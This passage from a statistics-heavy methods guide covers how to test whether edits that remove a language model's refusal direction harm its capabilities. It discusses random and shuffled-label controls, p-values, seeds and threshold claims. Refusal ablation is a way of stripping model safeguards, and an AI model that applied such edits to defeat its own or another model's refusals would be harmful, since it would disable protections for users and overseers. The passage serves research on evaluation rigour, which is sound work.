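In a made-up example, the refusal edit loses 3.0 points and 19 random edits range from a loss of 2.4 to a gain of 0.8. No random edit loses as much as the refusal edit, so p is 1/20, or 0.05. If one of them had lost 3.2 points, p would be 2/20, or 0.10. Scores on a small suite often tie, and the evaluator should count a tied random edit as one that did as much harm.

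Testing several abilities requires drawing more random directions. With five separate tests, a simple correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by five, so each test needs a p-value of 0.01 or lower, which takes at least 99 draws. Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws for each of three kinds of control. After correcting for the three comparisons, the smallest possible p-value was 0.03, above their threshold of 0.01. They used 320 draws of each kind in the main test.

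The p-value is also valid only if the researcher treated the real and random directions alike. If the researcher tried 20 candidate edits and kept the one that did least damage, comparing it with unselected random directions would make it look unusually harmless. In a fair comparison, the researcher would produce each of the m control results by drawing 20 new random directions and keeping the one that did least damage by the same criterion.

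Even a few random draws are useful. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared its vectors with five random ones of equal length and reported how the results varied with the choice of random vector. One standardised effect averaged 4.94 and ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06, so it depended little on which random vector was used.

An evaluator can get a p-value below the floor by assuming that the losses follow a normal distribution. Suppose five random edits lose 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 points and the refusal edit loses 3.0. The random losses average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.49, and a t-test of whether the refusal edit's loss comes from the same distribution gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.008, far below the floor of 0.17. But five values are too few to check the assumption, and the p-value depends on how often large losses occur, which is especially hard to estimate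 from five draws.

### Why seeds and items do not count as draws

More test items make the estimate of one random direction's effect more precise, but they don't show whether that direction is typical. Suppose random edits lower the score by one point on average, with a standard deviation of one point between directions. One direction might not lower the score at all. The evaluator would measure its effect with a standard error of about 0.7 points using 2,400 items, and almost exactly using a million. Even then, an estimate of the average loss based on that one direction would have a standard error of about one point.

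Repeating the experiment with other seeds has the same limitation if every run uses the same random direction. Nadaf notes that the three seeds resampled the training but not the subspace, and describes the control as one draw from the null distribution. The confidence interval around its result covers variation between prompts, not between random subspaces. By the formula above, the smallest possible p-value for that control is 0.50, however many seeds and prompts the study includes. Five random directions with three seeds each count as five draws. Treating them as 15 would wrongly lower the smallest possible p-value from 0.17 to 0.06.

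Each random direction has to be tested on every item in the suite. Drawing a new direction for each item would give a good estimate of the average harm, but no single random edit would have a score for the whole suite, so the evaluator could not rank the real edit against the random ones.

An equivalence test with a two-point margin and 11% churn needs 2,356 items, so running 99 random arms on all of them would require about 233,000 answers. The evaluator can instead run the random arms on a random subset of the suite, say 500 items, and compare them with the edited model's results on the same items. The p-value remains valid with fewer items, though the test is more likely to miss a real difference. The equivalence test against the original model still needs the full suite.

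## Shuffled-label controls

A shuffled-label control tests whether the examples used to build a refusal edit could cause a loss in accuracy, whatever their labels mean. Random directions can't test this because they don't depend on the examples. A direction calculated from real activations tends to lie along dimensions in which those activations vary, and the model may need these dimensions for ordinary tasks. For the control, the researcher keeps the examples, the method of calculation and the dose, but assigns the labels at random and builds a new edit. If the new edit lowers accuracy as much as the real one, building an edit from these examples in this way may be enough to cause the loss, even without the real labels.

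### Three ways to shuffle

The labels can be shuffled in several ways, and each relies on a different assumption about what would be true if the labels made no difference.

| Shuffle | What stays the same | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Permute labels across both groups | Number of examples with each label | Any example could equally well have had either label |
| Permute labels within categories | Number with each label in every category | Any two examples in one category could have exchanged labels |
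| Reverse matched pairs at random | One example of each label in every pair | The two members of a pair could have exchanged labels |

Shuffling labels across both groups is a valid control only if the groups differ in nothing but the label. Suppose the examples a model refused are mostly about chemistry and the ones it answered are mostly about cooking. Shuffling removes the difference in topic along with the difference in label. If the real edit then harms capability more than the shuffled one, that could be because it removed something about chemistry.

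Permuting labels within categories avoids this problem. The group labelled "refused" still consists mostly of chemistry examples, so the shuffled edit reflects the same difference in topic as the real one. But the categories have to capture every difference between the groups other than refusal. If refused prompts are also longer, and length isn't one of the categories, the shuffle will remove that difference.

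In a matched pair, the two examples are alike except for the property of interest. The researcher tosses a coin for each pair and swaps the pair's labels if it lands heads. The pair's shared topic cancels out, but the shuffle still scrambles any other consistent difference between the two examples. Luo and colleagues acknowledge such a difference in their own pairs, where one response always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". In 19 of their 30 planned checks on a second dataset, activations varied with the truth of the statement or the prompt template. Leaving out the least balanced shuffles changed none of their four decisions on that dataset, but they point out that this does not show that the assumption holds.

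Two ways of shuffling labels can give different shuffled directions even when the real direction is the same. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) used one correct and one wrong answer to every question, so the difference between the two groups' averages equals the average difference within pairs. If the researcher permutes labels across the groups, both answers to a question can get the same label, and differences between questions then enter the shuffled direction. Swapping labels only within pairs keeps those differences out.

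### How closely a shuffled direction can resemble the real one

Luo and colleagues tested a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B favour the truth over agreeing with the user. They measured how strongly the model preferred one of two given answers, and the direction raised this score by an average of 4.23 over 128 items. They compared this with three kinds of control direction, 320 of each, all at matched divergence. The first was fully random, the second was random within the eight dimensions in which activations vary most, and the third came from reversing pairs at random.

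| Control | Standard deviation of cosines with the real direction | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more | 95th percentile of effect | Draws with a larger effect than the real direction | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Random within eight dimensions | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Reversed pairs | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 | 0.016 |

At the preset threshold of 0.01, the average effect passed against both kinds of random direction but narrowly failed against the reversed pairs. Four reversed-pair directions had larger effects than the real direction, and the result would have passed if only two had. Those four had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real direction, so they were close variants of it.

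The full test also required the seventh-lowest of the 128 item effects to beat the controls, so that a good average would not hide items that the direction made worse. That effect failed against all three kinds of control. Luo and colleagues did not know how likely this part of the test was to detect a real effect, so they treat the result as a failure to establish specificity, not as evidence against it.

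They calculated the cosines after the main test, by regenerating every control from its stored random seed. Among the reversed-pair directions, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94. Across all 960 controls, those with a cosine near zero averaged 29% of the real direction's effect, those near 0.3 averaged 73%, and those near 0.9 averaged 97%. At matched divergence, a fairly weak resemblance to the real direction was enough to produce most of its effect. These figures pool controls that differ in more than their cosines, and come from a single behaviour in one model.

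### Why more pairs need not reduce the overlap

Even with many examples, a single shuffle usually leaves some of the real direction behind. Reversed pairs cancel unreversed ones, but a shuffle rarely reverses exactly half the pairs, so the surplus on one side remains. The real direction cancels completely only on average, over many shuffles.

Suppose that each pair's activations differ by 3 units along the real direction and by 4 units in some unrelated direction perpendicular to it. With correct labels, the 3s add up and the unrelated parts mostly cancel. If the researcher randomly chooses whether to swap the labels in each of 100 pairs, the 3s mostly cancel too. Sums of randomly signed numbers grow with the square root of how many there are, so the total is typically 3 × 10 = 30 units along the real direction and 4 × 10 = 40 units in unrelated directions. The resulting vector is about 50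 units long, and its cosine with the real direction is typically about 30/50 = 0.6 or −0.6.

With 10,000 pairs, the totals are 300, 400 and 500, and the typical cosine is still 0.6. Averaging over more pairs shrinks the leftover and the rest of the shuffled vector in the same proportion. The researcher then restores both by scaling the vector up to the required length or dose.

Luo and colleagues give the general formula. If dᵢ is the difference in activations within pair i and u is the real direction, scaled to length one, then

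standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = √(average of (dᵢ·u)²) / √(average of |dᵢ|²).

A depends only on how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the real direction, not on the number of pairs, so a cleaner set of pairs tends to produce more overlap. For the direction in the main test, A was 0.606, close to the measured value of 0.577.

They also simulated shuffles for 21 sets of stored activations from three collections of examples. The standard deviation of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. For the collection about "benign compliance", probably the closest of the three to refusal, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.87. All 21 sets came from two related series of Qwen models, so overlap in other models may differ.

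Other shuffles can reduce the overlap. In the invented example, suppose that topics also vary by 6 units in directions perpendicular to everything else. Permuting across groups lets that variation into the shuffled vector, and the typical cosine falls from 0.6 to about 0.23. But the control then differs from the real edit in how much topic variation it contains, as well as in its labels.

A balanced shuffle reverses exactly half the pairs, which removes the surplus. If every pair differs by the same 3 units, the overlap disappears. In real data, some overlap remains because pairs differ in how strongly they express the direction. However, a balanced shuffle can never produce the real labelling, which has no reversed pairs. The Monte Carlo p-value assumes that, when the labels mean nothing, the real edit is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and this is no longer exactly true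 with balanced shuffles.

Luo and colleagues used a balanced design in a later study, and note that their earlier overlap figures do not apply to it. A direction for continuing English text in French passed the full test in both models they tried, which shows that the test can be passed. However, none of the passes in that study held up in a sensitivity analysis that allowed for slight violations of the assumption that labels are exchangeable.

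### Why overlap narrows the conclusion

The test against reversed pairs is still valid when some controls overlap with the real labelling. If the labels mean nothing and the members of each pair are exchangeable, the real labelling is one more result of the coin tosses. Its effect is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the controls, so the rate of false alarms stays at the level the researcher chose.

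If the labels do matter, shuffled directions that closely resemble the real one will share its effect, making a real difference harder to detect. Passing this control is therefore strong evidence that the labels matter, but failing it may mean either that they don't or that the shuffled directions were too similar to the real one for the test to separate them. By contrast, passing the random control shows only that the real direction does more than nearly perpendicular ones. Many directions with a cosine of only 0.3 to the real one would probably pass it too.

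### Equal losses do not clear the refusal edit

The problem is worse for an edit that removes a direction, because removing a direction and removing its opposite are the same operation. A shuffled direction with a cosine of −0.9 therefore overlaps as much as one with +0.9. Random reversals are equally likely to produce positive and negative cosines of the same size, so about half of the reversed-pair directions in Luo and colleagues' main test would have had an absolute cosine of 0.5 or more.

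If a shuffled direction has cosine c with the refusal direction, removing it also removes about c² of an activation's component along the refusal direction, provided the rest of the activation is unrelated. This fraction is a quarter at a cosine of 0.5 and 81% at 0.9. If the cosine varies across shuffles with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.577, the average fraction is a third. A shuffled edit may therefore remove much of the refusal and cause the same damage to capability, through the same mechanism, as removing the refusal direction itself.

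In the hypothetical example below, the real edit lowers accuracy by 3.0 points. The last two columns show alternative sets of results for the same four shuffled edits.

| Arm | Cosine with real direction | Fall in refusal rate | Accuracy if the direction does the harm | Accuracy if the construction does the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real edit | 1.00 | 80 points | −3.0 points | −3.0 points |
| Shuffled edit A | 0.90 | 65 points | −2.4 points | −3.1 points |
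| Shuffled edit B | −0.80 | 51 points | −1.9 points | −2.8 points |
| Shuffled edit C | 0.20 | 3 points | −0.1 points | −2.9 points |
| Shuffled edit D | −0.10 | 1 point | 0.0 points | −3.2 points |

A researcher who ran only edit A would see a loss close to the real one under either explanation, and might conclude that the refusal direction was not responsible even if it was. Edits C and D distinguish the two explanations because they barely affect refusal. If they do as much harm as the real edit, something in the construction causes it. If they do none, the harm comes from what A and B share with the real edit. Subtracting the average shuffled loss of 1.1 points from the real loss of 3.0 would then understate the harm done by the refusal direction, since the 1.1 points include some of that harm.

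A report that uses shuffled controls should give the distribution of their cosines with the real direction, and each control's effect on refusal beside its effect on capability. The cosines take almost no computing because they need only the stored activations. A researcher can calculate thousands before running any arm on the test suite, to check whether enough shuffles have low overlap with the real direction to be informative. The researcher could reasonably set an overlap limit in advance and analyse the shuffles below it separately. As with balancing, selecting shuffles this way means the p-value is no longer exact, so the report should also include the result for the unselected set.

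If nearly all the shuffled edits overlap strongly with the real one, they can't be used to distinguish between the explanations. The random-direction control is then more useful, though it doesn't test how the edit is constructed.

### Shuffled and covariance-matched controls

Covariance-matched random directions also resemble real activations, but they test something different. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, explains that a covariance-matched control tests whether any direction with the typical geometry of activations moves the model's output. A shuffled-label control tests whether the fitting procedure has the same effect without the information in the labels. Lu used both ordinary random directions and shuffled labels for much the same reason.

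The choice of control decided the result in Eftekharizadeh's experiment. Models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a sentence saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong option, which made them far more likely to choose it. The experiment tested whether a model's later explanation of its answer still drew on that sentence. Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction for the option named in the sentence, removed it, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved towards those the model would have given if the sentence had named another option.

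In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the direction produced 0.28% of the movement that changing the sentence would have caused. This effect was reliably larger than that of the covariance-matched control, even though the control typically removed about 1.9 times as much of the activation. But directions fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect while removing about as much of the activation as the real direction did. The rule set in advance required this share to be reliably below 50%, so the claim failed. The claim would have looked well supported if the covariance-matched control had been the only one used.

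Eftekharizadeh calls the shuffled control a stress test and doesn't claim that it isolates the effect of the labels, because the shuffle also changed which options the fitting procedure compared with one another. Luo and colleagues' results also suggest caution, because if the shuffled directions overlapped with the real one, some of the 61 to 76% may be the real direction's effect.

A control built by the same steps as the real edit can still differ from it in size. In Llama-3.2-1B, a related edit that replaced the component along the direction met the criterion. But the edit made with the real labels was nearly three times as large as those made with shuffled labels, so its greater effect may have come from its size.

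### A within-category shuffle of refusals

Suresh and colleagues built a shuffled control for a refusal direction in a study that tried to increase refusal of questions that an image cannot answer. They sorted 5,000 examples by whether the unmodified model had refused or answered, and matched the two sets by question category. For the control, they permuted the labels within each category, which kept the number of refusals in each category unchanged. Refusal rates differed widely between categories. The smallest model refused 475 of 1,369 questions that depended on missing context, but only 51 of 1,006 subjective or philosophical ones. Permuting across all categories would have moved many "refused" labels onto subjective or philosophical questions, giving the control a different mix of topics from the real direction.

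They report the length of each vector before scaling.

| Model | Real vector | Shuffled vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 2.83 | 0.75 | 2.83 |
| InternVL3-8B | 2.81 | 0.32 | 2.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.79 | 1.68 | 11.79 |

The shuffled vectors are 11 to 27% as long as the real ones, because most of the difference between the groups averages out when the labels are random. If the real labels were unrelated to the activations, the real vectors would probably be about as short, so these lengths are evidence that refused and answered examples differ in their activations. The random vectors are as long as the real ones because the researchers set their length to match.

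Suresh and colleagues scaled all the vectors to the same length before applying them, which enlarged the shuffled vectors about four to nine times relative to the real ones. Without this step, the shuffled control would have been too weak for a fair comparison. But the scaling also enlarges any part of the real direction that remains in the shuffled vectors.

They do not report cosines, but they do report refusal rates. Under the two prompt conditions they tested, the shuffled directions changed the refusal rate by between −1.9 and 0.0 points, and every 95% interval included zero. A shuffled direction that strongly resembled the real one should have raised refusal, so these draws probably did not resemble it strongly.

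The random directions were less neutral. They lowered refusal in all six comparisons, and the interval excluded zero in three. This affects the largest contrast in the study, where the real direction produced 11.9 points more refusal than the random one. The difference alone doesn't show that 8.3 of those points came from the real direction raising refusal and 3.6 from the random direction lowering it.

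Each model had one shuffled direction, from a single seed. If cosines for refusal vary as widely as those Luo and colleagues found for truthfulness, another seed could have produced a direction close to the real one or to its opposite. To use this design for a capability claim, a researcher would need to run many shuffled directions for each model on the capability suite.

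## Thresholds, edit rank and orderings claimed from a few arms

Some reports make claims about kinds of edit rather than a single edit, for example that damage begins above a certain edit rank, that it grows with the strength of the edit, or that one method does less harm than another. The evidence for such claims depends on how many edits the researcher made independently. As with random directions, adding test items doesn't make up for having too few edits.

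In the constructed example below, a researcher makes one edit at each of four ranks and tests every model on the same 50 items. Rank 0 is the original model.

| Edit rank | Items right (of 50) | Accuracy | Difference from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 76% | |
| 1 | 39 | 78% | +2 points |
| 2 | 37 | 74% | −2 points |
| 4 | 38 | 76% | 0 points |
| 8 | 33 | 66% | −10 points |

The researcher reports that capability is intact up to rank 4 and that damage begins above it.

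### Correcting for several arms

The rank-8 model got eight items wrong that the original got right, and three right that the original got wrong. The exact McNemar p-value for this split is 0.23, so two equally good models would differ by at least this much nearly a quarter of the time.

Even that figure makes the result look stronger than it is, because the researcher compared four edited models with the original and would have reported a drop in any of them. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in four tests can approach 20%. Holm's correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. No corrected value may exceed 1 or be lower than the one before it. The rank-8 comparison has the smallest of the four p-values, so its corrected value is 4 × 0.227, or 0.91.

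Young applied the same correction to 20 capability comparisons, covering four edited models on five benchmarks each. The count has to include every comparison the researcher looked at, even those left out of the report.

The claim that capability is intact up to rank 4 is no better supported. The rank-4 model and the original each got 38 items right. But if they disagreed on 11 items, as the rank-8 model and the original did, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −11 to +11 points.

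### Locating a threshold

Even if the drop at rank 8 is real, the damage could begin at rank 5, 6, 7 or 8, because the researcher tested nothing between ranks 4 and 8.

There may also be no threshold. If each extra rank lowered accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, the expected scores out of 50 would be 38.0, 37.4, 36.8, 35.5 and 33.0. Every observed score is within 2.5 items of this line, and a single score has a standard error of about three items. The data therefore fit a steady decline about as well as a sudden one.

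"Threshold" can also mean the point where a smooth decline crosses a chosen level. *The Deterministic Horizon* uses it this way for puzzles that need a given number of exact steps. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles with 10 steps, 34% with 30 and fewer than 10% with more than 50. Its accuracy crossed 50% at about 22 steps, but the fitted formula puts the 95% crossing at about 2.4 steps. A study of edits could likewise report the lowest tested rank at which the loss exceeds the margin. This kind of threshold doesn't require a sudden change, but it depends on the margin.

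Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the scores makes a false alarm more likely. With five ordered arms, a break could fall in four places. If the arms are equally good and the researcher tests all four places and keeps the largest gap, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate rises to about 15%. This assumes independent arms and a known amount of noise in each score. Further choices, such as allowing two breaks or leaving out an odd arm, would raise the rate further.

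A fair test repeats the whole search on shuffled data. The five scores in the example have 120 possible orders. For each order, a program finds the largest drop between the average before a break and the average after it. In the real order, the largest drop is five items, from an average of 38 to the last score of 33. All 24 orders that end in 33 give this drop, and no other order gives one as large, so the p-value is 24/120, or 0.20.

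Testing on more items would not lower this p-value. If the arms are exchangeable, the last of the five will have the lowest score one time in five, however precisely the researcher measures the scores. To show that a single arm scored low because of its rank, the researcher needs to know how much scores vary between edits of the same rank.

### What more items can and cannot measure

Suppose the researcher tests the same five models on 500 items and every proportion stays the same. The rank-8 model now loses 80 items and gains 30, giving a p-value below 0.00001, which is still well below the threshold after correction. This shows that this particular rank-8 model is worse than the original, but another rank-8 edit, made from a different sample of examples, might not have reduced capability.

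An estimate of the average loss at one rank has two sources of error. If r is the number of independent edits at that rank, n the number of items and σ the standard deviation between edits, then roughly

standard error = √(σ²/r + churn/n).

The formula is slightly pessimistic for several edits because it treats the error from the choice of items as the same for all of them. The table uses an invented σ of 1.5 points and a churn of 11%.

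| | 500 items | 5,000 items | 50,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit | 2.1 points | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Five edits | 1.6 points | 0.8 points | 0.7 points |

With one edit, testing 100 times as many items lowers the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.5, and adding more items cannot lower it further. Five edits on 500 items are about as informative as one edit on 5,000.

The relevant sample size depends on the claim. Young tested each model on 972 harmful prompts to see whether newer models keep more refusal after an edit than older ones do. For a claim about newer models in general, the sample size is the number of release pairs, and the main study had four. For one class of edits, the average change from older to newer was +12.8 points, with a 95% interval from −13.9 to +39.5. The pairs differed so much from one another that adding run-to-run variation moved the ends of that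 interval by at most 0.1 points, and more prompts would hardly have narrowed it.

*The Deterministic Horizon* has the same imbalance. It used 5,000 puzzles for each model and condition, but its rule relating the 50% crossing point to a model's width (the length of its activation vectors) rests on four models. The two with 7 to 8 billion parameters cross at 19 and 20 steps, and the two with 70 to 72 billion both cross at 28. With only two clusters of sizes, many rising curves fit equally well, and the paper reports that a rule based on parameter count fits at least as well as its own. It also notes that the wider models have more layers and parameters, and presents the relation as an empirical trend.

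Scoring the same model again does not add an arm. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images and text, ran one model three times with different seeds, and the standard deviation was below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. Its documentation warns against using this figure to judge whether two models differ, because the repeats used the same items. The repeats also used the same finished model, so they don't measure how much a newly built one would differ.

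### How much repeated edits differ

In a study from November 2026, Young made ten edits to two smaller models and then repeated each with a second random seed. The refusal rate changed significantly in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and a maximum of 25.2. With the first seed, one method appeared to leave 14.2 points more refusal in one model than in the other, but with the second seed the difference was zero. Three of the ten repeats also used a different batch size (the number of prompts processed together), so the seed may not explain every change.

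Pairs of runs give an estimate of run-to-run variation. If dᵢ is the difference between the two runs of edit i, and there are k edits, then

σ = √((d₁² + … + dₖ²) / 2k).

Young's estimate of the standard deviation for a single edit was 9.2 points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 16.1. At that value, the difference between two edits made once each has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points.

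Run-to-run variation limits how much the prompt-level tests can establish. In the main study, Young made 16 comparisons of refusal between older and newer models. Twelve differences were significant under McNemar's test with Holm's correction, but only five exceeded twice the standard deviation expected from run-to-run variation. Only one did so if refusal rates were assumed to vary less between runs when they are close to 0% or 100%. The data did not support one assumption over the other. Young also had to borrow the estimate of run-to-run variation from smaller models, and larger ones may be more or less stable.

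These figures are for refusal, and capability may well vary less from run to run. Young cautions that capability differences of one or two points are within the noise, because each main edit was made only once.

Singh's August 2026 audit provides more direct evidence about capability. It included an experiment on two methods of compressing models to 4 bits, both of which use a small sample of text to decide how to compress. Singh drew five samples from the same collection of text, gave each to both methods, and tested four models on MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the method that scored higher with one sample scored lower with another.

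Two nearly equal methods can easily change order between samples. If they were exactly equal, five independent comparisons would fail to agree on a winner 15 times out of 16. The result therefore shows that the gaps were small compared with the variation between samples, so someone who used one sample could have reported either order. On GSM8K, the two methods' averages for Qwen2.5-7B differed by 0.58 points, while changing the sample moved one method's score by up to 4.8 points. The order held for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the averages were 9.7 points apart.

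On MMLU, the less stable method's standard deviation between samples was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error due to the choice of items. On GSM8K, with 1,000 items, the two were about equal. Averaging over all five samples was steadier. When Singh resampled both the items and the five samples, the order of the averages stayed the same more than 95% of the time in six of the eight combinations. Singh warns that this does not show five samples are enough in general.

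Studies that train models repeatedly have found similar amounts of variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed that sets the starting values and data order for training. The choice of 1,000 test items gave each score an uncertainty of about ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. In *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), which trained models on ancient texts, the standard deviation over three seeds was about half the width of the 95% interval from resampling test sentences.

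Repeated runs can also show that there is less noise than first estimated. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models with 16 combinations of design choices. With one run per combination, there were as many effects to estimate as results, so no results were left to measure noise. A substitute method that assumes most effects are zero gave a standard error of 0.0102 in units of loss for each effect. After a second run of every combination and three more runs of one of them, the estimated standard error was 0.0013 for an effect averaged over two seeds. The paper notes that this estimate assumes independent errors, although the runs shared their streams of training data.

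A few repeats give only a rough estimate of the variation between edits. If the scores of five edits have a sample standard deviation of 1.5 points and come from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.9 to 4.3 points. Resampling doesn't solve this problem. *The Deterministic Horizon* reported standard deviations instead of bootstrap intervals because its three runs per condition allow only ten distinct bootstrap samples.

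### Trends and orderings

A researcher may predict that accuracy will fall with each increase in rank, or that method A will do less harm than B, and B less than C. If the arms are equally good and independent, and no scores tie, every order is equally likely.

| Arms | Possible orders | Chance of the predicted order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 24 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% |

Three arms in a perfect order are therefore weak evidence. The probability of getting a perfect order by chance doubles if the researcher would also have accepted the reverse order. These probabilities apply only if the researcher wrote the order down beforehand, since the scores will always come out in some order and it's usually possible to think of a reason for it.

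*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes a system entered in an image-evaluation contest, reports an apparent benefit from more training data that was entirely due to variation between training runs. With one training seed, the error rate on 1,000 items fell steadily from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew through four sizes. With three new seeds, the curves crossed one another, and their average stayed between 3.97% and 4.07% at every size.

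A correlation over a few arms is similarly uncertain. Fisher's method converts a correlation r to ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n arms. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then converting both ends back to correlations, gives a 95% interval. For a correlation of 0.9 over five arms, the interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.99.

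In the rank example, the correlation between rank and score is −0.88, with an interval from −0.99 to +0.03. Nearly all of it comes from the last arm, rank 8. Without that arm, the correlation over the other four is −0.24. The method also assumes that both quantities are normally distributed, which is doubtful for ranks the researcher chose, so even these wide intervals are only approximate.

The gap between the best and worst arms can look large even when all the arms are equally good. If five models with a true accuracy of 75% each answer a separate set of 50 items, the highest and lowest scores will differ by about 14 points on average. Using the same items for every model reduces this gap. If each pair of models disagreed on 22% of the items, as the first and last arms in the example do, the average gap would be about 11 points, compared with 12 in the example.

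With large suites, run-to-run variation becomes the main reason methods are ranked in the wrong order. Suppose method A scores one point higher than method B on average, and scores from repeated edits by either method have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Comparing one edit from each would put B ahead 32% of the time, even with unlimited test items. Averaging five edits from each lowers this to 15%.

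Testing the same models on more benchmarks doesn't solve this problem. If the model edited with method A beats the one edited with method B on five benchmarks, but the researcher made only one edit with each method, A's edit may just have turned out well. The results are good evidence that one model is better than the other across several abilities, but weak evidence that A is the better method.

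Several strengths of one edit aren't independent arms either. When Nadaf added the persona vector at five strengths, including zero, misalignment rose with every increase. This is good evidence that the strength of that vector matters, but it doesn't show how steeply misalignment would rise with a vector built from other examples. Even for this vector, the slope was uncertain, with an estimate of 2.21 and a 95% interval from 0.50 to 3.98.

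### Separating edit rank from what changes with it

Even if repeated edits confirm a loss at rank 8 and none at rank 4, the number of directions may not be the cause, because other things usually change with it.

| What may differ between ranks | How to hold it constant or average it out |
|---|---|
| Dose | Compare edits of different rank at equal divergence on neutral text |
| Which directions the edit changes | Make several edits at each rank from separate samples of examples |
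| Method and objective | Use the same method and objective at every rank |
| Search effort | Try the same number of candidates and choose among them by the same rule |

Removing more directions usually disturbs the activations more. Even with random directions, removing eight takes away about eight times as much of an activation's squared length as removing one. A rank-8 edit may therefore do more damage than a rank-4 edit only because its dose, the size of the disturbance, is higher. If the difference disappears when the doses match, the researcher should attribute it to dose.

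An apparent threshold in edit rank can also come from one particular direction rather than from the number of directions removed. Researchers often build a higher-rank edit by adding directions to a lower-rank one. If the sixth direction carries something the model needs for arithmetic, the model will do badly at arithmetic after every edit of rank 6 or more. The scores will show a sharp threshold at rank 6, although removing that one direction alone might do the same damage. If the directions were recomputed from a fresh sample of examples, the harmful one would probably appear at a different position or not at all, and the threshold would move or disappear.

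The bias from picking the best of several noisy scores also grows with the number of candidates. In the earlier example it was 3.7 points for the best of 20, and it would be 2.3 points for the best of five. If the researcher reports the same scores used to make the choice, the method with 20 candidates gets an advantage of 1.4 points over the method with five. Scoring the chosen candidates on new items removes this bias. But when candidates truly differ, a longer search also tends to find better ones, so the comparison still partly reflects how much each method was searched.

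Many of these factors changed together in Young's comparison of two families of edits. One family changed between one and six directions and the other changed up to 50. The families also had different objectives and searched different ranges of settings. Both had the same nominal number of trials and the same limit on first-token divergence, but the limit affected the choice of edit in all eight runs of one family and in 15 of 24 runs of the other. Young therefore treats the results as a comparison of families, which cannot show what rank contributes.

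### A design that could support a threshold claim

Finding where damage begins requires closely spaced ranks around the suspected threshold, such as ranks 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 in the example. At each rank, the researcher makes several edits, each with a new sample of examples, a new seed and a full search. If every edit used the same seed, the arms would not be independent. Young used the same seed for every main edit, so searches over the same range of settings began with the same 30 random trials, and in two pairs of models they ended at identical settings.

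The number of edits limits how strong the evidence can be. If rank makes no difference, and there are r edits at each of two ranks, every way of dividing the 2r scores into two groups of r is equally likely. The table gives the smallest two-sided p-value that a permutation test can produce on this basis.

| Edits at each of two ranks | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
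| 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.008 |

As with the random-direction draws, a t-test can go below this limit by assuming a normal distribution. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained two versions of a model three times each and tested all six on the same 3,213 programs. A t-test across the seeds gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008 on four measures, although a shuffling test can't reach significance with three runs per version. If the normal assumption is reasonable, three runs may be enough for a difference this large compared with the spread. Each version had one run on four processors and two runs on two, so that a common effect of hardware would not favour either version.

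Detecting smaller differences takes more edits. If the standard deviation between edits is 1.5 points and the true difference between two ranks is three points, a t-test with three edits at each rank would detect the difference less than half the time, even with unlimited items. With five edits at each rank, it would detect the difference almost 80% of the time.

Each rank also needs several random-direction controls of the same rank, and a separate check of the dose, to test whether any drop between ranks is specific to the refusal edits.

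This need not take more answers than a conventional experiment with a large suite. Five refusal edits and five random edits at each of five ranks make 50 arms. Testing each arm on 500 items takes 25,000 answers, the same as testing five arms on 5,000 items each. Making 50 edits may take more work than making five, especially when each needs a search. If the researcher wants to call the model intact at a given rank, that rank also needs the full number of items for an equivalence test against the original model.

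The first round of results can suggest where the threshold lies. The researcher then writes down a specific prediction, for example that the average loss is at least two points greater at rank 7 than at rank 6, and tests it with new edits on a fresh confirmation set of items. Because this is a single planned comparison, the search over possible breakpoints no longer inflates the false-alarm rate. The test needs new edits as well as new items, because if the original rank-7 edits happened to be unusually harmful, they would do badly on the new items too.

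A steady decline, like a threshold, would make rank 7 worse than rank 6, so confirming that difference isn't enough to claim a threshold. The researcher also has to predict that the loss stays within the margin at every tested rank up to 6. Each of those ranks must then pass its own equivalence test, with enough edits to estimate the average loss at that rank.

A researcher who can make only one edit at each rank can still report every model's net difference and interval. In the example, the most the researcher can claim is that the one rank-8 model scored 10 points below the original on 50 items, with a 95% interval from −23 to +3 points.

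## Reading the published capability results

A reader can check six things in any report that capability is intact: whether the researchers declared a margin, compared the models item by item, tested enough items, ran null controls on capability as well as on refusal, repeated the edit, and released the results for each item. In three studies, researchers removed refusal and scored the edited models on ordinary tasks. None of these studies meets all six criteria, but their figures still give a rough idea of how much such edits reduce capability.

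### Thirteen models in 2024

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models on six benchmarks before and after the edit. The averages below are in percentage points and are calculated from their scores for each model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change | Range over 13 models | Models that fell |
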